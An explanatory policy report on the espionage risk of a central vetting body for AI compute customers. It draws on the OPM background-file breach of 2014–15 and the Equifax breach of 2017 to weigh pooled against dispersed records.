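# Central Custodians of AI Computing Customers' Data as Targets for State Espionage

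## What a central vetting body for AI computing customers would know

Training a large AI model means running one calculation for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips at once. Most developers do not own that many chips, so they rent them over the internet from a compute provider, a company that owns the chips and the data centres that house them. Most compute providers are cloud companies, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are among the largest. A provider therefore learns from routine billing who is working on the most ambitious models and roughly how big the work is.

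Governments would like to know who the customers of AI compute providers are and what they are doing. Some 2026 proposals would have a single independent vetting body check this and report its conclusions to regulators, while keeping the underlying records to itself. AI developers would then not have to hand their files to a government. But the vetting body would become a custodian, meaning an organisation that stores other people's sensitive records, and holding many AI developers' files in one place would make it an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. In the 2010s, intruders broke into two large stores of personal files, at the US government's personnel office and at the credit bureau Equifax. Whether a new store would be more dangerous than leaving the records scattered among the providers depends largely on what the records contain.

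### Where the idea comes from

The model for vetting AI computing customers is banking. The US Bank Secrecy Act and the later USA PATRIOT Act require banks to establish who a customer is and who really owns it, look harder at riskier customers, keep watching their accounts, and report anything suspicious to the government. Bankers call this know-your-customer, or KYC. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) worked out what a US scheme might look like.

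Two worries led to proposals for vetting AI computing customers. The first was that Chinese companies could get around US export controls. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use the chips remotely, and American providers had no obligation to verify who was logging in. The second was that the models themselves could be dangerous, wherever their makers are. A government that wants to regulate the most powerful models first has to find the people building them, and computing power is a convenient place to look because it can be counted.

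The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, used to train the model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But the figures come from the developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU, the US nor the UK had an independent technical way to verify them. A compute provider can supply a second figure because it bills by the chip-hour. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed, with an allowance for the time it spends below full speed, gives the number of FLOP.

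The identity part of the check would resemble the one for opening a company bank account. Egan and Heim list the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, directors, senior managers and board. For key personnel and every beneficial owner (someone who controls the company or holds at least a quarter of it), the provider would collect the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, and the number of a government identity document. The customer would also outline what it wanted the computing for, and the provider might look into anyone to whom the customer sublet the chips.

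The provider would then compare the customer with a government profile of high-risk cases. Egan and Heim suggest the profile might include warning signs such as a place on a US sanctions or export blacklist, board members with ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, large flows of data to or from such a country, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. The provider would refer cases that fit the profile to the government.

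### What the provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, asked how much of this information providers would have to start collecting. They read privacy policies, held six interviews with large and small commercial providers, and found that very little of the information would be new to providers.

| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
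| Customer details | Legal names, billing address, bank and card details, identity documents, internet addresses and times of access | Yes, though a customer can falsify much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and a customer can hardly falsify it |
| Readings from the whole cluster of machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Readings from single machines | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it |
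| The work itself | Code, training data, the settings of a training run | Not normally |

The first row and the owners and executives that a KYC check adds form an identity record, which contains a customer's legal name, owners, executives, addresses and contact persons. The next three rows form a workload record, which covers the chips, hours, location, total computation and declared purpose. The last row belongs to neither record. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored with the rest of the customer's data, which providers do not open without permission unless the law requires it or they must do so to keep the cluster working. Some newer chips can also isolate a customer's work so that the provider has no technical means of seeing it. Stealing all of a vetting body's files would therefore not give a thief any trained models.

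An analyst could infer more from the workload record than its fields list, however. Heim and colleagues point out that an order for tens of thousands of chips on one fast network already strongly suggests that the customer means to train a large model. More detailed measurements allow more specific inferences. Researchers at MIT published measurements from more than 3,000 computing jobs, and software trained on them could sort AI jobs among ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are wary of that figure because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also think even a 5% error rate may be too high for a system that reports people to a regulator. An intelligence analyst could tolerate more errors, since a wrong guess would waste an afternoon rather than lead to a false accusation.

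The list of customers worth spying on would also be short. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, and few organisations can pay for that. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall either far below any sensible threshold or well above it. Regulators could therefore leave nearly all customers alone, but a spy with access to the records would also benefit, because they would already identify the few customers above the threshold.

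### Splitting the work among providers

These records are now dispersed, with each provider holding the files on its own customers and no common store. Pooling them would put the files on many providers' customers in the hands of one custodian. The argument for pooling starts from a practice familiar to banks, called structuring. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid attention began to break their money into smaller amounts, across several days or accounts. This became so common that US law now treats it as an offence in itself.

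A customer can structure a training run. Suppose it wants to carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP, and that each provider must report any customer that passes 5 × 10^25. With a single provider the customer crosses the line halfway through. If it divides the run evenly among four providers, each of them sees

10^26 ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is half of the reporting line, and nobody reports anything. Someone with all four accounts in front of them would add them up to 10^26, twice the line. In chips, going by the estimate above, each provider would rent out 15,000 H100s for 90 days. Egan and Heim propose early warnings, for instance at 50% and 80% of a threshold, and in this example the lower one would go off at each provider just as its share of the work finished. A fifth provider would bring the shares down to 40%, and then no alarm would sound at all.

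A training run is harder to divide among providers than a sum of money, because its chips exchange data constantly. Heim and colleagues, writing in 2024, assumed that large runs need chips in the same place. The customer might therefore do better to use the providers in turn, moving the partly trained model from one to the next and using 60,000 chips at each for about 22 days. Providers could catch this without pooling their data. Sixty thousand chips would pass 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 45 days, so a provider that tracked the rate of computing as well as the total would notice that the customer could cross the threshold, even if it left early. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both for this reason. A customer using 15,000 chips at each of four providers in parallel would stay under a rate limit more easily. This requires training one model across distant sites, and Ansari counts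 distributed training among the principal threats to rules based on computing power.

A central vetting body could add up a customer's computing use across several accounts only if it knew that they belonged to the same customer. A customer with something to hide would open each account through a different company, so the body would need to know the owners, directors, addresses and sources of payment behind each company. A foreign intelligence service would want those details too. A database that held only company names and FLOP totals would be a much less attractive target, but it would miss the customers who most need to be caught.

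Providers could instead compare their customer records directly. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. It would reveal that two providers serve a company with the same tax number. It would not link two shell companies whose records share no entry, because someone would have to read both files to suspect a connection. Egan and Heim also warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about their customers, although US authorities have said that a well-designed exchange of information on cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. A neutral central body seems attractive partly because it might avoid this antitrust problem.

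### The law at the end of 2026

The US came close to a general duty to check cloud customers, but it has not adopted one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and for identity checks on foreign customers of cloud providers. The Commerce Department followed with a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, but the proposed rule also rested partly on a 2021 order, so the revocation did not remove all of its legal basis. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025.

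The text still shows what an official version of these files would look like. It covered only foreign customers. For each one, a provider would have recorded names, addresses, beneficial owners, email and telephone contacts, means of payment, including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets, and the IP address and time of each login. The provider would have kept these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, protected them with encryption or something similar, and limited access to staff who needed them.

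The Commerce Department itself would have received much less. Each provider would have sent the department an annual certificate that described its checking procedures, gave the number of its customers and the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify, and listed its foreign resellers. The customer files would have stayed with the providers. But providers would also have had to report large training runs by foreign customers, so the department would have held a small central pool of data on the most interesting cases.

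The Remote Access Security Act is not in force either. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It would let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled chips as it now licenses their shipment, changing a practice of nearly twenty years under which renting out computing power did not count as an export. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to a CNBC report relayed in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

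Meanwhile the Commerce Department regulated chip sellers through an interim rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the law will presume a seller knows this if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information to verify compliance, and that linked data centres count together towards the threshold. TechCrunch estimates the threshold at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is one-eightieth of the chips in the example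 above, so the checks will cover much smaller customers than the handful of developers that Egan and Heim had in mind.

The November rule spreads customer data across more firms rather than creating a central store. The Commerce Department expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks that foreign data centres carry out, including who owns or controls their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Firms that sell chips to a provider will therefore hold facts about its customers that previously only the provider held. The department also considers rentals to Chinese companies to have been unlawful since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If it is right, some old customer files are now evidence of unlawful rentals.

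### What a foreign service would want with the files

Heim and colleagues expect that, with the US and China competing to lead in AI, states would have strong incentives to misuse any access that an oversight scheme gave them. Their examples concern legal compulsion. A 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens and companies to help the country's intelligence services on request, and in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. States could also steal the data. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not expert hackers backed by a state. A new vetting body would probably have less money for security than Microsoft or Google.

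They do not describe how a thief would use the records, so the uses below are inferences from the fields those records contain.

The most obvious use of a central vetting body's records to a foreign intelligence service would be to see who is training what, and at what scale. A workload record might show that a developer has held 60,000 chips at a named site since March. From that, the service could learn that a very large run is under way, and in which building, months before any announcement. Its estimate of the run's size would be rough. Egan and Heim note that developers use two to four times as much computing as the final run needs, because they experiment first. But up-to-date figures for every large developer in the country, even rough ones, would be very useful to a government deciding how hard to push its own AI programme.

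Identity records name the executives and owners of each AI company and the staff who deal with the provider, and for some of them include home addresses, birth dates and document numbers. Someone could use these records to write a fraudulent email that mentions the right contract and appears to come from the right account manager. A recruiter of agents would care more about nationality and place of birth, which suggest who may have family within reach of the foreign government.

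A pooled file could also expose customers that want to stay hidden. Some cloud companies hold classified data for governments, and a defence or intelligence agency might also rent chips through an inconspicuous contractor. That contractor could stand out in the file because it spends heavily on computing but has no product. Leaving such customers out of the scheme would help, though perhaps less than hoped, because an analyst who knew a data centre's size could subtract the listed customers' usage from its capacity and suspect that hidden customers were using the rest.

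Finally, a foreign service that rents chips through front companies could use a vetting body's files to learn which of its fronts have aroused suspicion, which it could not learn from ordinary billing records. The rule proposed in 2024 would have required providers to record how they resolved each substantive discrepancy in what a foreign customer told them. Anyone who stole such notes could see which fronts had passed, which had failed, and what had given them away, and could design the next front to avoid the same mistakes. Keeping the raw records away from the regulator does not solve this, because the conclusions alone would reveal which fronts were under suspicion.

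A spy would use these files differently from a fraudster, although the card and identity numbers in them would serve a fraudster too. A fraudster has to use or sell what he takes. Money goes missing, victims complain, banks cancel the cards, and the data loses its value fairly quickly. A spy has no reason to let anyone see the data again. He can keep it for years and match it with other records, such as travel bookings, to learn things that neither set shows alone, which is known as linkage. Some of the data would still be useful years later, such as birth dates and the fact that a certain engineer once looked after a certain cluster. If a vetting body lost its files and no fraud followed, that would therefore be little reassurance, and the credit monitoring that companies usually offer after a breach would not detect a spy's use of the data.

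## The Office of Personnel Management, 2015: background files in one agency

In 2014 and 2015 intruders copied files on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. Most of those people had never worked at OPM, which held their files because it investigated people for other agencies. Before a department gives someone access to classified information, an investigator checks whether that person is trustworthy by confirming their degree, past jobs and old addresses, looking for a criminal record, and talking to neighbours and former employers. These checks are much the same for a Navy engineer as for a Treasury accountant. Most agencies left them to OPM and its contractors and used the findings to make their own decisions. A vetting body for AI computing customers would do a similar job for regulators.

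### What applicants had told the government

People who need a security clearance fill in a questionnaire called Standard Form 86, or SF-86. ISOO's *Update on Recent Cyber Incidents at OPM* (2015), a notice from the office that oversees the government's classification system, describes the contents of these forms and the files built on them. Applicants give their Social Security number, their education, and where they have lived and worked. They also give the Social Security number of a spouse or partner, and personal details of parents, siblings, other relatives and close friends. They list the foreign countries they have visited and people they know there. They report their criminal and financial history, any mental health treatment, and any illegal drug use. Some files included fingerprints and notes from investigators' interviews.

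The government asks about debts and drugs partly because a foreign intelligence service could use them to put pressure on an employee. A service that obtained employees' honest answers would therefore know whom to approach and how. An identity record of an AI company's director would reveal far less.

OPM thought it highly likely that the theft affected anyone it had investigated since 2000, and said it might also have affected people investigated earlier. Jason Chaffetz, the Republican who chaired the House of Representatives' oversight committee, told Dark Reading that the theft affected people who had applied for federal jobs in the mid-1980s, including some who were never hired.

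### Two intruders and one expulsion

The House Oversight Committee, under Chaffetz, spent a year investigating the breach. Its *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) begins in July 2012, a date based on malware that investigators found three years later, and leaves most of the following year blank. According to the committee's report, quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), OPM had logged so little of its network traffic that the country "will never know with complete certainty" which documents the attackers took.

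Clearer traces date from November 2013 and come from an intruder whom the committee calls Hacker X1. On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (Tucker, 2016) reports that the department's detection system, Einstein, had picked up suspicious data flows leaving the network between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m. X1 took documents about the systems that held the background files. Someone who worked on the response told the committee that the documents would show an attacker how OPM had built those systems and might contain the names of accounts and machines.

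OPM delayed expelling X1 while it worked with the FBI, the National Security Agency and others to watch him, hoping to learn how he moved around the network and what he was after. The delay was defensible, because expelling an intruder early can leave defenders unaware of his other ways in. But X1 kept getting closer to the background files, and in May he put software that records keystrokes on the computers of several database administrators. Jeff Wagner, who ran OPM's security operations, later told the committee's investigators that the risk by then was "having them in too long". On 27 May, 68 days after the first warning, OPM carried out a plan it called the Big Bang. It reset administrators' accounts, gave new accounts to users whose old ones X1 had taken over, and disconnected the affected machines.

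The plan worked against X1, but a second intruder, Hacker X2, had already logged in on 7 May with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out investigations for OPM. He had then installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way to return. OPM did not know about him, so it did not reset his access. In June he connected to servers that supported background investigations, and he probably also reached OPM's mainframe.

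X2 began copying the background files on 3 July 2014 and continued into August, according to an official timeline described in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). Also in July, OPM responded to press reports about the earlier break-in by saying that no personal information had left its network. In October X2 moved to a data centre at the Department of the Interior, where OPM kept its personnel records. He copied those records on 15 December and the fingerprints after that.

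| What the intruders copied | When | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about OPM's systems | By March 2014 | No personal records, according to OPM |
| Background-investigation files | 3 July to August 2014 | 21.5 million |
| Personnel records | 15 December 2014 | 4.2 million |
| Fingerprints | Around 26 March 2015 | 5.6 million |

OPM noticed the intrusion on 15 April 2015, when a tool it had installed in December to decrypt traffic showed something odd. A contractor's employee traced the traffic to opmsecurity.org, an official-sounding web address registered to Steve Rogers, the real name of the fictional Captain America. Two days later, US-CERT entered details of the incident into Einstein and found that the personnel records were also at risk. By 23 April it had found signs of the December theft in old traffic records. Einstein had detected X1 a year earlier, but it relied on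 recognising known threats, and nobody had yet given it the details it needed to recognise X2.

According to the official timeline, the intruders were out of OPM's systems by 24 April. A former Homeland Security official told FCW that this seemed rather quick, because it is easier to be sure that malware is gone than to be sure that the hackers are gone.

X2 went undetected for 343 days, from his login on 7 May 2014 to the discovery on 15 April 2015. He spent the first 57 days finding his way to the background files, then began to copy them, and OPM took another 286 days to notice. The committee also found signs of activity connected with this theft dating from December 2013, which would bring the total to about sixteen months.

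### How many people

OPM announced the loss of the personnel records on 4 June 2015 and of the background files on 9 July, and the two figures overlap. The background files contained the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people: 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners. The personnel records covered 4.2 million current and former employees, of whom 3.6 million were also in the background files. The total is therefore

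21.5 + 4.2 − 3.6 = 22.1 million people.

The stolen fingerprints do not add to the total of 21.5 million people, because everyone whose prints the intruders took was already in it. OPM took five months after discovering the breach to work out what it had been storing. It first said that 1.1 million people's fingerprints had been stolen. In September 2015 its press secretary raised the number to 5.6 million, explaining in *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015) that OPM and the Defense Department had found archived records they had not analysed before.

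The figure of 22.1 million covers people whose Social Security numbers were in the files, but not the parents, friends and foreign acquaintances whom applicants named without giving a number. OPM reassured these people that much of the information about them was in public directories anyway. That is a fair answer about identity theft, but a spy would care about the connection between an official in Washington and a cousin in Shanghai, which no directory would show.

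### Was it preventable?

*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated advice from the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. Government inspectors had warned OPM since 2005 that its systems were insecure, according to The Register (2016). They repeatedly complained that OPM ran systems without a valid authority to operate, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to use. In 2014 the inspector general called the growing number of these systems "alarming", according to Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*.

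The most important missing control was two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a card, along with a password. The White House budget office had told agencies to use it years earlier, but OPM had given it to only a small fraction of its staff, according to the government technology magazine GCN (2016). OPM was also slow to deploy tools that could detect malware. A Cylance official said the company's tool "lit up like a Christmas tree" when OPM finally used it.

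OPM spent very little on security. According to figures published by the House Oversight Committee, it spent $7 million in fiscal year 2014, when the background files were being stolen from its network. That was about 32 cents for each of the 22.1 million people affected. The Department of Agriculture spent $88 million that year.

OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert, disagreed with much of the report. She said it did not fully reflect "where this agency stands today" and that the attack had led OPM to hire experts and strengthen its defences. This is a weak reply to the charge that the attack was preventable, because it concerns what OPM did afterwards.

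The committee's Democrats raised a better objection. Elijah Cummings, their senior member, said he could not support the report because some of its criticism was unfair and it did not deal properly with the contractors. According to CyberScoop, the Democrats' rebuttal partly blamed KeyPoint, which had reportedly stored OPM credentials improperly. But according to the official timeline, nobody knows how X2 got the credentials.

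KeyPoint may have been careless with its passwords, but a stolen password was enough to get in because OPM required nothing more. The committee argued that two-factor authentication for remote logins, which OPM adopted in early 2015, would have shut the intruder out. To stop X2, OPM would have needed it in place by 7 May 2014, before he installed his backdoor. Chaffetz also thought OPM should have secured its data and "pulled the plug" in March 2014. Expelling X1 earlier would not by itself have kept out X2, who arrived in May with a valid login, so the decision to watch X1 probably mattered less than the lack of two-factor authentication.

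The report's detail is also more qualified than its headline. A passage quoted by Krebs on Security (2016), a news site about computer crime, says that basic controls and faster use of new tools could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated the theft". That seems about right, because well-resourced attackers who wanted these files would have tried again, but they would have had to work much harder, and OPM would have had a better chance of catching them before July.

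### The contractors' copies

Attackers also stole background files from OPM's contractors, which had to collect information on the people they investigated. By December 2013 attackers were trying to break into both KeyPoint and USIS, another firm that carried out background checks and had access to OPM's servers. They may have reached USIS months earlier. The first notices about the thefts from the two companies, in 2014, went to tens of thousands of people for each company, compared with the 21.5 million whose data was in OPM's own store.

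This gives some support to both critics and defenders of pooling. Breaking into a contractor yielded far fewer files than breaking into OPM did. But being small did not make the contractors safer, and a government that had left all its background checks to dozens of such firms would have had dozens of targets to protect.

The government had the weaknesses of both arrangements. Contractors kept copies of files and also held credentials for the central store, so a theft from one contractor could give the thief access to everything in the store. A vetting body could end up in the same position. Compute providers would keep their customer files after sending copies to the body, because they need them for billing, and each provider would need some way to connect to the body's systems.

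### Who did it

US officials blamed China, though the government's timeline of the breach did not include a culprit's name. The House committee did not investigate the question in much depth. It thought the Axiom Group had probably carried out the break-in that OPM discovered in March 2014, and that Deep Panda, which others had linked to the Chinese military, had probably carried out the one it discovered in April 2015. Both attributions were based on malware and methods that resembled those used in earlier attacks publicly associated with the same groups, according to Federal News Network. That is reasonable evidence but not proof, since one group can borrow or imitate another's tools.

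OPM had said the attacks of 2014 and 2015 were unrelated. The committee thought they were probably connected and possibly coordinated, because they had the same target and were similar in sophistication and timing. The documents X1 stole would certainly have been useful to X2, but nobody has shown publicly that X2 had them.

In July 2015 OPM said it had no information suggesting that anyone had misused or passed on the files. That offers little reassurance when the suspected thief is a spy. The files might also be matched with health-insurance and hotel records stolen later. Because the CIA did its own background checks, an American diplomat missing from OPM's records might be a CIA officer. Krebs on Security, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the CIA withdrew several officers from the embassy in Beijing mainly for this reason.

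### The files change hands

OPM's director resigned. The government offered the 21.5 million people affected at least three years of credit monitoring, which Congress later extended to ten. By June 2016 OPM reported that all its users had two-factor authentication, that only government-owned computers could connect remotely, and that new software would stop Social Security numbers from leaving the network without permission.

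The committee's main recommendations mostly called for better protection: newer systems, stronger technology chiefs, more security staff, and "zero trust", a design in which getting inside a network does not by itself give access to anything. Only one, that agencies should use Social Security numbers less, would have reduced what there was to steal. Nobody in charge seems to have seriously considered breaking up the central store of files. In 2016 President Obama made the Defense Department responsible for the computer systems behind background investigations, and in 2019 the investigations moved there too.

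The new custodian is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). It carries out 95% of the government's background investigations, about 2 million a year, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2025), testimony by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. DCSA serves 115 departments and agencies and around 13,000 outside organisations. The CIA, the FBI, the State Department and the National Security Agency are among the few that may do some or all of their own investigations. The records are therefore still pooled in one agency, though this agency has much stronger reasons to think about foreign spies than OPM had.

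The move has gone slowly. The Defense Department began work in 2016 on a replacement for OPM's systems, called National Background Investigation Services, and planned to finish it in 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2024, it had spent $2.4 billion on building the replacement and keeping the old systems running. It paused development early that year, then decided to modernise the old systems instead of building an entirely new one. In September 2025, ten years after the breach, systems inherited from OPM were still running on OPM's network, including the Personnel Investigations Processing System, which still handled investigations.

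GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2024) examined the security of six of these systems, three new and three inherited. It found that DCSA had fully completed only 11 of the 16 tasks that Defense Department rules require in preparing to manage security risks. DCSA had not assessed risks for the agency as a whole or for the individual systems. It was also choosing its security controls from a version of federal guidance that had been out of date since 2020 and lacked the newer categories for personal information and suppliers. The Defense Department has since carried out all 13 of GAO's recommendations, including one it had initially rejected.

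That is good progress, but much of it concerns plans, policies and assessments. In September 2025, GAO was still auditing whether the technical defences work. It planned to restrict circulation of the results because of their sensitivity. This is sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it means people whose records are in the system cannot judge how safe those records are.

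*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), the most recent public audit, reported to Congress in February 2026 that DCSA finally had a reliable cost estimate, which put further spending at $2.2 billion through fiscal year 2031. DCSA still had no reliable schedule. It hoped to finish development by the end of fiscal year 2027 and retire the old infrastructure a year later, but it had not analysed which delays would hold up everything else. The officials in charge said that such an analysis did not suit how they developed software.

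At the same hearing, DCSA's acting director, Justin Overbaugh, said the agency was struggling because it had tried "to accumulate more missions" and neglected its main one, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. That main mission has also grown. The government now checks many people with clearances continuously instead of waiting for the next full investigation, and these automated checks produced over 100,000 alerts for review in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025, up from about 30,000 a quarter two years earlier. A vetting body that began with a few large AI developers could easily be asked, similarly, to watch more companies more often.

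### What would be different for AI computing customers

A vetting body would start with new systems instead of decades-old software that is hard to secure. This advantage would eventually fade, and it may be smaller than it seems, since GAO found gaps in the planning for both DCSA's new systems and its old ones.

The body would also hold records on far fewer people, perhaps thousands rather than millions, and its files would not cover their mental health or drug use, so a breach would do much less harm to private lives. But a small store is easier to steal. X2 needed weeks to copy OPM's background files, and Einstein had caught X1 because suspicious streams of data were leaving at night. The identity and workload records of the few dozen largest AI developers might fit in an email attachment, and a tool that flags unusually large transfers would be of little use against someone stealing them.

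A stay as long as X2's would be more damaging at a vetting body in one respect. X2 gained relatively little by remaining after he had copied the background files, because most of what they contain is about the past. Workload records change every day, so an intruder who spent 343 days inside a vetting body could watch developers start and finish training runs throughout that time.

The contractor's login is probably the most useful warning. A vetting body that dealt with forty compute providers would have forty sets of outside users, and it could not ensure that all of them protected their passwords. It could, however, require a second factor from the first day and limit each provider's account to submitting records on that provider's own customers, with no ability to read anything else. Someone who stole one provider's login would then get no further into the pool.

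Brian Krebs, who runs Krebs on Security, raised another possibility that got little attention in 2015. A source in the intelligence community had asked him whether intruders who could read OPM's files for so long might also have changed them, and given clearances to people already working for a foreign government. Krebs never heard a good answer, and there is no public evidence that it happened. The equivalent at a vetting body would be someone changing a front company's status from suspicious to approved. Regulators who received only the body's conclusions would have no records of their own to check them against.

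The public knows as much as it does about OPM because outsiders could force the agency to explain itself. Even so, the House Oversight Committee got full cooperation only after it issued a subpoena in February 2016, seven months after its first request for documents. OPM also had an inspector general who had criticized its security for years, although its leaders did not listen. An independent vetting body, especially a private one, might have no inspector general, so its founders would have to decide who could inspect its systems and what would happen if it ignored the findings.

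## Equifax, 2017: records pooled from many lenders

Between May and July 2017, intruders copied personal details of nearly 148 million Americans from Equifax, one of the country's three largest credit bureaus. That was more than half of American adults, and few of them had chosen to deal with the company. Equifax is in some ways a closer precedent than OPM for a body that would gather records from rival compute providers, because it is a private company that collects records from many other companies, some of which compete with each other.

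### What a credit bureau does

Before lending someone money, a bank wants to know whether that person repaid other banks. It does not know which banks to ask, and they have little reason to help a competitor. Credit bureaus solve this problem by collecting lenders' reports on their borrowers and merging them into one file per person. American lenders send these reports voluntarily, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), an audit of the Equifax breach. The bureaus also collect data from phone companies, utilities and public records.

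Equifax and its two big rivals, Experian and TransUnion, sell lenders a person's full credit report or just a score, which estimates how likely the person is to repay. Landlords, insurers and employers buy from the bureaus too. The bureaus also sell identity checks, writing questions that only the real person should be able to answer, such as one about a recent loan, for the buyer to ask an applicant. Equifax's largest federal customers for these checks were the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service. The IRS used them to check that a person requesting an old tax return was the one who had filed it.

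The identity check comes closest to what a vetting body would do, because the tax office can check whether an applicant is probably genuine without holding the credit file. A bureau can also detect patterns that no single lender could, such as a person taking out loans from five banks in the same month. Splitting a training run among several compute providers is a similar pattern.

A credit bureau is an imperfect analogy for a vetting body. Bureaus sell the underlying records as well as conclusions drawn from them, so they need many more outside connections than a vetting body would. Buyers can switch bureaus, but regulators would have only one vetting body. And an AI developer, unlike many consumers, would know that the body had a file on it and could afford lawyers.

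### A warning that missed the right people

On 8 March 2017 US-CERT, the Homeland Security team that had also warned OPM, publicised a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many companies use to build websites. The flaw let outsiders run commands on a site's server. Equifax used Struts for its dispute portal, where people could upload documents to contest mistakes in their credit reports.

Equifax forwarded the warning to its system administrators, but its mailing list was out of date and left out the people responsible for installing the patch. About a week later it scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the portal. Unidentified outsiders had already found the portal by scanning Equifax's systems on 10 March, two days after the warning. They got in with a ready-made tool and confirmed that they could run commands, but took nothing. Equifax treats this intrusion as separate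 from the theft, which began on 13 May, 66 days after the warning.

The thieves used the portal to query other databases. One search led them to a data store containing personal information and unencrypted usernames and passwords. They used these credentials to get into 48 more databases unrelated to disputes. Equifax had not segmented its network, meaning it had not put barriers between systems that had no need to connect.

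Over the following weeks the thieves ran about 9,000 queries. Only 265 of them found unencrypted personal data, according to a passage from the House Oversight Committee's report quoted by Tech Monitor. Most of the queries were therefore exploratory. Equifax did not limit how often anyone could query its databases, and officials told GAO that normal work would have needed far fewer queries. An alarm for unusual numbers of queries might have caught the thieves before they found much. Such an alarm would suit a vetting body particularly well, because its staff would look up only a handful of companies a day.

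The thieves took the data out in small pieces, through encrypted web connections that looked like ordinary traffic. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but it needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic token that authenticates a machine. The certificate had expired, so the device had been letting traffic through uninspected. On 29 July an administrator making routine checks renewed the certificate and then saw signs of an intruder. Equifax blocked several internet addresses, then noticed more suspicious traffic from an address that a German internet company had leased to a Chinese provider, according to the House Oversight Committee (2018). On 30 July Equifax took the portal offline.

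The intruders' dwell time, from entry to discovery, was about 76 days, or 141 if they were also the March visitors. The second intruder at OPM had a dwell time of 343 days. At both organisations, the defenders found the intruders when a tool began to decrypt traffic that nobody had been reading. Any custodian that buys such a tool should probably also assign someone to check that it keeps working.

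### Where the official accounts differ

GAO and the House Oversight Committee investigated separately and published figures that do not quite match.

| | GAO | House committee | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases the thieves reached | 3 behind the portal and 48 others, so 51 | 48 | The committee's figure leaves out the portal's own databases |
| How long the certificate had been out of date | About 10 months when the theft began | 19 months | The two figures run to different dates, which explains only part of the gap |
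| Americans affected | At least 145.5 million | 148 million | The committee's figure includes a group that Equifax identified later |

The disagreement about the certificate is the hardest to explain. GAO counted ten months without inspection before the theft began. Adding the two and a half months of the theft gives about twelve and a half, still six and a half short of the committee's 19. GAO got its number from Equifax officials, while the committee investigated for 14 months and reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). The committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 needed to monitor business-critical domains, so the officials may have had a different certificate in mind. The committee's figure seems more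 likely to be right, but on either figure the device's inspection was not working at any point during the theft.

The number of victims rose because Equifax kept finding more. It first announced 143 million. Then it realised that a query it had thought unsuccessful had in fact returned data on another 2.5 million people. In March 2018 it identified 2.4 million whose names and partial driver's licence numbers the thieves had taken. Adding everyone up gives

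143 + 2.5 + 2.4 = 147.9 million people,

which rounds to the committee's 148 million. This is slightly too high, since Equifax told GAO that some of the last group were already in the earlier total.

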